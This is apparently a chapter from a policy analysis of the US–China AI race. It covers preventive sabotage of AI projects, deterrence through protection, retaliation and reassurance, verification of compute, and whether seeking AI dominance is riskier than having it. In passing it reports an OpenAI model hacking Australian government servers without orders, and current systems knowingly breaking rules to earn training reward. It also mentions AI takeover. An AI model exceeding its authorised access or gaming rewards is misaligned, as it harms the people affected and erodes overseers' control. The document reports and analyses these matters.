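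Games with several competing teams can test that case more directly. In Intelligence Rising, teams typically play governments such as the United States and China as well as AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say concern about this has grown over time. Burdette and Demelash, however, think the leader is more likely to attack. Players may also be bolder than governments because they have only a few hours to win and nobody will die.

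The rules of a war game can also produce its result. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes games in which AI models made the decisions. In earlier work by Kenneth Payne, models had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In the new games, the models chose ways out of the crisis until the designers changed the game. The article suggests that escalation depends on the objectives the designers set rather than on the models' tendencies, though the evidence comes from only three cases with a few runs each. Human players might respond to objectives in the same way. For example, if a designer tells the Chinese team that it loses when the United States gets AGI, the team has nothing to lose by attacking near the end of the game.

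### What China says and does

Chinese public statements emphasize miscalculation and loss of control more than the need to stop an American monopoly. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government warned that AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, undermine trust and escalate conflicts. An essay published by CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that describing the relationship as an "AI race" makes trust harder to rebuild. It recommends small practical steps instead of a grand agreement.

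If China's leaders feared losing control of AI, they would have a reason to cooperate with the United States and slow their own projects. But if they also thought an American company was about to cause an intelligence explosion, they would have a reason to sabotage that company, even if they had no wish to win the race.

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments described the results differently. According to Lonergan, China called for continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement.

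A government that wanted to deter an American bid through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would have to make clear what it would not tolerate. A general statement about human control is too vague, because every American AI company could claim to comply with it. Public statements are also weak evidence about covert plans, since a government preparing to hack a foreign AI company would gain little by announcing it.

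China may be able to keep up without attacking anyone. It could be a "fast follower", letting American companies pay for expensive discoveries and then copying or adapting them. DeepSeek's success with a much cheaper model in January 2025 made this look feasible. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which is consistent with this strategy. China's latest five-year plan is more ambitious, calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Both are consistent with a plan to follow for now and lead later.

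A fast follower has little reason to launch a preventive attack. It expects every American lead to be temporary, and it would lose the work it hoped to copy if it destroyed the leader's project. But an intelligence explosion could quickly change that.

In the earlier example, the leader finishes its models in months 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25. If China is always six months behind, then in month 18 the leader has two models and China has one, so following seems to work. A little over five months later the leader has five models and China still has only one, although China has not slowed down. Its government might stop being relaxed about the race within a few months, when it has the least time to think.

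Companies can also make it harder for rivals to catch up by not releasing their best models. A Chinese laboratory can study a model that is on sale, but it needs spies to learn from one that the developer uses only for its own research.

Lonergan notes that China's leaders see AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the party as well as to international security. An American AI that could turn Chinese citizens against the party might therefore alarm them even if their nuclear weapons were safe. This makes it harder to predict whether China would attack from the military balance alone.

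### The false report about a Chinese ship

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) discusses a dangerous incident between the United States and China that CNN revealed on 18 September 2026. That spring, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to write an intelligence report. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Acting on this false intelligence, the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

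In this incident, the U.S. military was reacting to bad information from AI about a supposed nuclear shipment, not to China's AI projects. Intercepting the ship would have been an older kind of preventive action, meant to stop a weapons program before it succeeded. The incident is therefore not evidence that the United States wants to attack China to win an AI race.

Biddle argues that the mistake could have led to human extinction. That would have required a clash at sea, Chinese retaliation and then nuclear escalation, none of which was certain. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it and found none, and the dispute ended without fighting. An armed interception would have been more dangerous than that search, but it would not have made war inevitable.

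The false report is better evidence for accidental war than for preventive attack, but it is relevant to both, because a government deciding whether to strike an AI project would rely on the same kind of intelligence. An analyst might ask a model to summarize thousands of intercepted messages from a Chinese laboratory, and the model's summary might wrongly put the laboratory weeks away from superintelligence. Officials who already feared a Chinese breakthrough would be inclined to believe it.

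AI can also create a crisis by acting without orders. During Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), writes that the case raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. If an American model broke into a Chinese AI laboratory in the same way, Chinese officials could not distinguish it from the covert sabotage they might expect in a race for AI monopoly. Washington could use the new communication channel to explain that it was an accident, but Beijing might not believe it.

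## Ways to make an attack less tempting

A government that leads in AI can discourage an attack on its projects by making the attack less likely to succeed, by threatening to punish the attacker, or by making its rival less afraid of falling behind. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller calls these approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Mueller focuses on the decision to attack because discussions of AI and stability often focus on the fears that might drive a state to it.

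Under the formula in *Why a rival's growing lead can make war look rational*, sabotage is worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds its expected cost. In that example, sabotage had a 30% chance of averting a loss of 4, so its expected gain was 1.2, while its expected cost was 0.6, including a 5% risk of war. Protection would remove the incentive if it cut the chance of success below 15%. Reassurance would do so if it convinced the rival that its loss would be less than 2. A threat of retaliation would have to add more than 0.6 to the expected cost.

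### Protection

Mueller's protective measures include defenses against missiles and hackers, decoys, hardened buildings, and spare capacity, some of which could be in allied countries. None of them depends on a threat or a promise, so the rival does not have to guess how the leader will behave later.

The owner has to pay for all this in advance, and the precautions may slow the AI work they protect. Partial protection can also be worthless. Suppose a saboteur has ten ways into a project, each with a 30% chance of success. If the owner cuts the chance to 5% for nine of them, the saboteur will use the tenth and still have a 30% chance. Mueller therefore wants experts to play the attacker and look for weaknesses the owner has missed.

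Protection cannot deter an attack when the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. If the attacker loses 0.01 by attempting a hack and risks no war or punishment, a 1-in-400 chance of averting a loss of 4 is enough to justify the attempt. A leading project should therefore expect constant attempts and prepare to recover when one succeeds.

Protection can also look like preparation for a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification combined with secrecy as a sign of hostile intent. Mueller replies in effect that most of these defenses add little offensive power. Which of them is right depends on what the state protects. Backup systems for banks and hospitals help a country survive an attack without helping it dominate anyone. A bunker around a site that is automating AI research protects what a rival fears. A spare training site is harder to interpret, because it is insurance against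 an attack but also adds computing power for a bid for monopoly.

Mueller uses "preempt" in his label to mean disabling the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, for example by hacking its cyberwarfare units. He warns that this could escalate into a major war between the United States and China.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy based on resilience. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" a first strike does not have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

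AGI Rideout could discourage both sides from attacking. China would gain less from attacking a resilient American industry, and an American president who expected the United States to survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centers. The strategy would do little against a rival with a true decisive strategic advantage, so it fits best with Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence will hold. Some countermeasures could also alarm China. A defense against AI-guided missiles, for instance, might stop some of the missiles China relies on for retaliation.

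Resilience might also make states less afraid of being second to develop advanced AI. A July 2026 paper from RAND compares the competition to a pentathlon and suggests that a state that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead by handling AI accidents well. A government that believed this would have less reason to attack the state that got there first.

### Threatened retaliation

Retaliation may be cheaper than protection for the United States, because it already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. However, threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a losing player will happily give up a rook to take a queen. The leader would have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI projects.

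Nuclear weapons probably deter a missile campaign large enough to cripple American AI, since even a small chance of nuclear war is alarming. But few people would believe a nuclear threat over one corrupted training run, and nobody knows how severe an attack would have to be before the threat became believable.

Efforts to make smaller threats believable have drawbacks. A precise public promise to retaliate is embarrassing to break, but it tells the rival how much damage it can do safely. A government could also put data centers near cities, so that a strike would kill civilians and make retaliation more likely. This might prevent some attacks, but it would make any that did happen much worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend putting data centers away from cities because they want any strike to stay limited.

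Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to punish. Suppose sabotage has an expected gain of 1.2, a direct cost of 0.1 and no other risk, and that retaliation would reduce the attacker's payoff by 5. Sabotage is then worthwhile unless the chance of being identified and punished is above 22%. A victim would almost certainly know who launched a missile strike, but might never trace a flaw that a bribed engineer planted in its training software. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. He considers better tools for tracing attacks plainly desirable, because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone who has not attacked.

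A mistaken accusation could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a country might instead sabotage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China.

### The RAND case against threats of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on a threat to sabotage a project before it succeeds. In March 2025, the month the proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections:

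- Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could use it to block the attack, so the threat might not deter it.
- Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing what the RAND researchers called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

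The objection that a saboteur would have to hit hundreds of places is strong against missile strikes but weak against hacking, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try first. A saboteur that only wanted to delay one company's training run would not need to hit that many. Poor intelligence is a more serious problem because it affects every kind of sabotage.

The RAND researchers also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defense. Their answer may settle who is to blame, but a government acting in self-defense can still misread its intelligence reports.

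Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI development. They would also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr considers it most important for the country to prepare its society for attacks and accidents by dispersing data centers, strengthening cybersecurity and practicing how to keep essential services running.

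Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The other measures are supposed to make the promises easier to keep, since a government with good intelligence and strong AI is less likely to panic about a rival's breakthrough. They could also undermine the promises, because China may see heavy American investment to avoid falling behind as a bid for monopoly.

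Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, advancing unevenly across fields, and taking years to produce usable weapons. A rival would then never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled makes this less certain, although faster research does not immediately produce submarines or missiles. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep in a true intelligence explosion, when it would matter most, though resilience would still be useful.

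### Reassurance

A state deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace it expects. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders saw no acceptable alternative. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States would have nothing to deter if Chinese leaders were content with American leadership in AI, but Mueller calls that an ambitious hope at present.

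Sharing the benefits of AI could make peace more attractive. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. Rented computing power fits this better than exported chips because the supplier can still cut it off. In the worked example, access worth 0.1 a year forever has a total value of 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. If sabotage were certain to end that access, the attacker's expected loss would rise from 0.6 to 1.6, exceeding the gain of 1.2.

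Rewards, like retaliation, require the leader to identify the saboteur, since it cannot withdraw a benefit from a rival it has not identified. Reducing the rival's fear avoids this weakness, because a rival that sees no reason to sabotage a project will not do so even in secret. The commitment problem makes this difficult, since a leader might stop sharing once nobody could force it to continue. Shared technology can also make a later attack more effective.

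A state has to show restraint through its actions, because foreign governments usually trust actions over words and are slow to change their opinion of a rival. Leaving its AI projects open to attack would be a striking way to do this, but Mueller points out that the American AI industry is so large, and spread among so many private companies, that it would be hard to make it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone.

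Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe give this advice some support, because players who expected AGI to bring a large advantage favored more aggressive measures. However, AI companies' statements on this subject get more attention than the government's, and bold claims help the companies attract investors.

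The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests that rivals could eventually use AI to switch from offensive to defensive weapons, which would make everyone less vulnerable. This could work well for defenses against drones or hackers, but not for missile shields, which can undermine nuclear deterrence.

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, makes a much more ambitious proposal. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". No country would have a large enough lead to be worth attacking. But the leading state would have to give up its advantage while still worrying about secret projects elsewhere, which could also use the published research.

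### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both contributors to the Perry World House collection, disagree about whether speed would help. Kreps argues for moving quickly because a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress invites miscalculation. The early nuclear age was such a period, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Kreps also wants openness, which could come from published tests, chip use and similar evidence.

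Kreps also expects AGI to prevent some misunderstandings. A government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move. Rival governments could keep their own systems secret but agree on common simulation methods, so that their forecasts would be more alike. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened up first could be at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive, and that leaders might trust a mistaken forecast.

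Brundage thinks speed is the danger because developers in a hurry cut corners. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax some safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers often had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage also fears that military AI systems could start a war by reacting to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The balance in AI can change within weeks, whereas the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and rules for nuclear crises.

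A calculation shows what they disagree about. If each uncertain year carries a 2% risk of war, the total risk is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over 5, so shortening the period is better if the yearly risk stays the same. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total over 5 years is about 41%. The 5-year total equals the original 20-year total when the faster path's yearly risk is just under 8%, so moving faster helps only if it less than quadruples the yearly risk.

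Much of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage comes from their different forecasts. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. That weakens the case for deliberate acceleration, because the uncertain period may already be short. Kreps's argument for openness does not depend on the speed of the race.

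### Enforcing a standard and striking without one

Brundage wants governments to agree on basic safety and security standards, check that everyone follows them, and reward those who do. He thinks agreement is possible because neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI or let terrorists steal it.

A state that broke the rules might lose access to advanced chips, then face tariffs or a trade embargo. In extreme cases, such as when a project removed human oversight from dangerous research, a coalition of states that followed the rules could threaten military action. Brundage concedes that this may look much like a preventive strike. But the coalition would be responding to a violation of a clear standard, while a preventive attacker acts on its own forecast, partly because no standard exists.

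A government that knows the rules can avoid an attack by obeying them, and graduated penalties give it time to back down. A state facing a purely preventive attack may have no such option, because the attacker objects to its growing power rather than to anything it has done.

The distinction is much weaker if the target never accepted the standard or if nobody neutral can judge violations. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they said they were enforcing United Nations disarmament resolutions. Many other governments disagreed, and the invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons. If American officials wrote AI rules without China and then threatened Chinese data centers for breaking them, China would probably see an ordinary preventive attack.

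### What a rival could verify today

A foreign government can already estimate reasonably well how much computing power another country has, but learning who is using it is harder. In 2025, for example, Chinese companies flew hard drives full of data abroad to train models on foreign computers.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside could distinguish civilian from military work, or permitted from forbidden work. A rival today could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly built a second Colossus 2, but it could not rule out that the existing one was automating AI research.

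Brundage suggests requiring each country to account for how it uses its computing power, so that as little as possible is unaccounted-for "dark compute". The standard would have to be very strict. If the United States had computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and accounted for 95% of it, the remaining 5%, equal to 500,000 chips, would still be about six times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Special hardware could eventually confirm what a chip was doing without revealing company secrets, but earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

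The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that counting and capping works for weapons but not for AI, which is a general-purpose technology. It also warns that China, being behind, would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. An agreement would therefore have to reassure American officials about China as well as Chinese officials about the United States.

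Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, agree that ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AI, because inspections thorough enough to be useful would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. This could reduce suspicion of ordinary commercial AI, but it would do less about a bid for AI monopoly, since a company automating its own research might have no military system to distinguish.

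### The limits that AI companies proposed in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing AI development. Experts assess these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In an essay on pacing the most advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned of grave danger if China took the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A Chinese official could reasonably read Amodei's essay as a plan to make American dominance safer for Americans.

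OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

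The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. A company could then make its models much better at research with little change in the perplexity scores its rivals were monitoring.

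Even with a better measure, safeguards would address only China's fear that an American company might lose control of its AI. China would still fear what the United States might do with a well-controlled superintelligence.

The limits could reduce this fear if they held the leader back long enough for others to catch up. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one. If each limit lasts a year, the Chinese company catches up after six months and the two stay level until the next step. If each limit lasts three months, the American company moves on before the Chinese company reaches it. OpenAI's proposal ties each step to safeguards rather than to a rival's progress, so a company that was good at safety could keep its whole lead. Chinese officials would also need some way to check the scores, including those of models the companies had not released.

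## Whether seeking AI dominance is more dangerous than having it

While a bid for AI monopoly is under way, it may provoke sabotage or war, or its developers may rush and lose control of the AI. If the bid succeeds, one government, or a few people within it, could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently.

People who want the United States to win an AI race worry mainly about who would hold the monopoly, and they want a democracy to hold it. Their critics answer that seeking a monopoly could be ruinous whoever wins.

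### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race to build superintelligence usually believe that it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) don't defend these beliefs, but argue that anyone who holds them should expect a race to go badly.

A rival that shares the leader's beliefs would see the leader's project as a threat to its own existence and might attack the project. If the project survived, it would produce an AI able to defeat any army, so its makers would be as helpless as everyone else if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they could use the AI against their own country as well as its rivals. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore give a few officials or executives the means to carry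 out a coup.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rivals do not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the leader has little reason to race against them.
- The leader hides its project, which would be very hard at the necessary scale.
- The rivals think they can win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

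They dismiss the possibility of unaware rivals too quickly. If a rival did not yet understand the technology but soon would, a government might reasonably race to build a lead in the meantime. But the rival would have to overlook some of the largest construction projects in the world and American politicians' speeches about winning the AI race.

Governments may also hold these beliefs to different degrees. Suppose American officials see a 40% chance that superintelligence would be decisive and Chinese officials see a 10% chance. The Americans might think a race worthwhile, while the Chinese might not think the danger large enough to risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies fully only when both governments are nearly certain that superintelligence would be decisive.

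Their argument about losing control depends less on what rivals believe. To be decisive, an AI would have to overcome the rivals' best AI as well as their armies, so the leader would have to gain a large lead before rivals could copy its methods or interfere. That would require a sudden acceleration, leaving developers little time to check whether methods for controlling one model still worked on the next.

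*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a similar point about safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior also lose most of their value if fear of competitors keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. There is already some evidence of the danger, as Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training.

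Supporters of a race reply that better AI also helps safety research, because researchers can study more realistic systems and use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But a treaty with China, a new law or a public debate takes time, no matter how capable the available AI is.

They also list several largely independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, including takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. A technical solution to the control problem would remove only the first. As an invented example, if five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. If a race raised each danger's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one would rise to about 34%.

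Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that leading in AI would bring dominance. A country with very advanced AI might easily dominate one that had only today's models, but a rival one or two steps behind might be able to defend itself. An intelligence explosion could create a large enough gap, but it would make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no government would have the advantage.

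### When holding back is the better choice

Even if both countries would be better off without a race, each might race out of fear that the other will. The table shows how much a state gains from each outcome, using three sets of payoffs from *Against racing to AGI* and then one from *The Manhattan Trap*. The numbers rank the outcomes and are not measurements.

| Outcome for one state | Race supporters' view | With greater dangers and a smaller prize | With gains from cooperation added | Katzke and Futerman |
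|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above | Never better | Never better | 33% | 11% |

The bottom row follows from Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is worth more when *p* is above one in nine.

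Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint if the other shows it. The states then need only enough confidence in each other's restraint, which imperfect inspections might provide.

The third column shows that the dangers of a race are not enough to establish this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at that stage, but with those payoffs it is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would have its own benefits.

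The payoff from racing while the rival holds back matters just as much. If it rose from 2 to 9 in Katzke and Futerman's version, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive will want much better inspections than one that thinks rivals would catch up.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. Racing then looks less risky. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

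However, the rival's behavior is not fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think a state makes a race more likely by racing. In later work, Rendall and colleagues see little sign of an all-out race so far. The American and Chinese governments have not imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

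### The case for a wide lead

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American bid for AI dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance, and compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years defeated Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, in a 100-hour ground campaign.

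Aschenbrenner argues that a close race is the most dangerous kind for safety. A developer that is 24 months ahead can stop work for 6 months to fix a problem and still be 18 months ahead. If it is only 2 months ahead, the same pause would put it 4 months behind, so it will be tempted to carry on without fixing the problem. A developer with a long lead could also move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe.

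Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be a poor substitute because a country could gain too much by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few hundred more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because the first country to break it could overpower everyone else.

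Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This is the most promising part of the plan, because it would give the losing side a future worth preserving. But it also faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, since China would have to trust a promise from a country that might soon be able to disarm it.

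A formal model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, partly supports Aschenbrenner. In the model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because each thinks it could win by moving slightly faster. A state with a large lead can be more cautious, but if it pauses, the state behind may race harder because it has a chance to overtake. Both pause only if their fear of losing control is strong enough. They are also more willing to pause if the winner's advantage is small or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

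Roussel and colleagues leave out the possibility that the weaker state attacks, and that possibility is the main problem with a wide lead. A rival two years behind may see force as its only chance, because it has less hope of catching up than a rival two months behind. A wide lead therefore gives the United States time to work on safety but also gives China a reason to strike.

Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger and writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". States would want to disable one another's data centers before anyone used superintelligence to build a perfect missile defense or a huge force of drones. The proposed deal is partly meant to prevent such a last-minute attack. But the United States would make its offer only when victory was clear, so the most dangerous period would come before the offer.

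Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes both that China will not start a preventive war and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI, but in their judgment it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

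Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works best if the United States is far enough ahead to be careful and China is not frightened enough to attack. Nuclear deterrence could allow both, but then the lead would not be decisive, and the United States would lose much of its reason to seek it.

### The danger of a rivalry that never ends

A failed or abandoned bid would leave the world with several competing powers, which would also be dangerous. In a 2005 note, *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. It would be strong enough to prevent any threat to its position, so it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states may never solve together.

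Without such an authority, even a small risk of war adds up. If the chance of a major war were 0.5% a year, it would be about 22% over 50 years and 39% over a century. Deterrence would have to work every year, including under arrangements meant to keep power divided, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rendall and colleagues say nuclear deterrence is almost statistically certain to fail in the long run.

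The best argument for accepting the dangers of a bid is that a ten-year risk of war may be worth taking if the bid ends a risk that would otherwise last for centuries. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can also have drawbacks and risks, so critics of a bid have to account for those too.

The yearly risk need not stay constant, though, because rivals can learn to manage their crises, as the Cold War superpowers did. If the risk began at 0.5% a year and halved every 20 years, the total risk would not exceed about 13%, however long the rivalry lasted. Continued rivalry could then be safer than an attempt to end it by force.

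A divided world also makes it easier to recover from bad government. Bostrom observes that when one state adopts a disastrous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbors can overtake it and its reformers can see a better example abroad. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, and new surveillance technology might make it permanent. This is an argument against the result of a successful bid, even a peaceful one.

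### Whether another kind of bid would be safer

**A quick bid** might succeed before rivals could prepare a strike, but its developers would have just as little time to make sure they could control the result. Rivals that expected a quick bid might also act sooner and on weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of a company that automates its research.

A secret bid would have to hide its power supply, its chips and the movements of well-known researchers. The Manhattan Project had tighter security than any AI company, and Soviet spies still got into it. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma: spies who get into the project can steal its work and erase its lead, but a rival whose spies are kept out may decide that an attack is its only way to keep up. Very strict security could also drive away talented researchers and force the project into a single place, where one strike could destroy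 it.

A spy might also discover that the project was failing, which would weaken the dilemma by giving the rival a reason to wait. But secrecy also prevents courts, legislators and voters from supervising the project, so the people who run it would face fewer checks if it succeeded.

Aschenbrenner prefers that the United States lead a coalition of democracies to superintelligence. If several governments had to approve major decisions, no single leader could easily take over the AI. This mainly reduces the danger after the coalition succeeds. China would still be excluded, and might fear this richer and stronger group of opponents more than the United States alone. A larger project would also have more people who might leak its secrets.

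The argument is weakest against **a bid agreed by rivals**, because a country that shares control of a project has little reason to bomb it. Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, modeled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working.

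An AI version would face similar problems. The United States would have to give up a lead before it could be sure China had no hidden project, and China would have to open its laboratories before it could be sure the United States would share. If the partners overcame these problems, haste would be much less of a danger because nobody would be racing them. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could also share its benefits more fairly than one created by the winner of a contest. But it would still put the whole world under one authority.

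The two countries could cooperate on a smaller scale even if they kept competing. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to likewise share methods for controlling AI. This would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but not a rival's fear of American dominance.

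### Comparing the two dangers

Expert surveys give only a rough idea of which danger is larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, they put that chance between 5% and 10%, but still put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralization of power above 10%.

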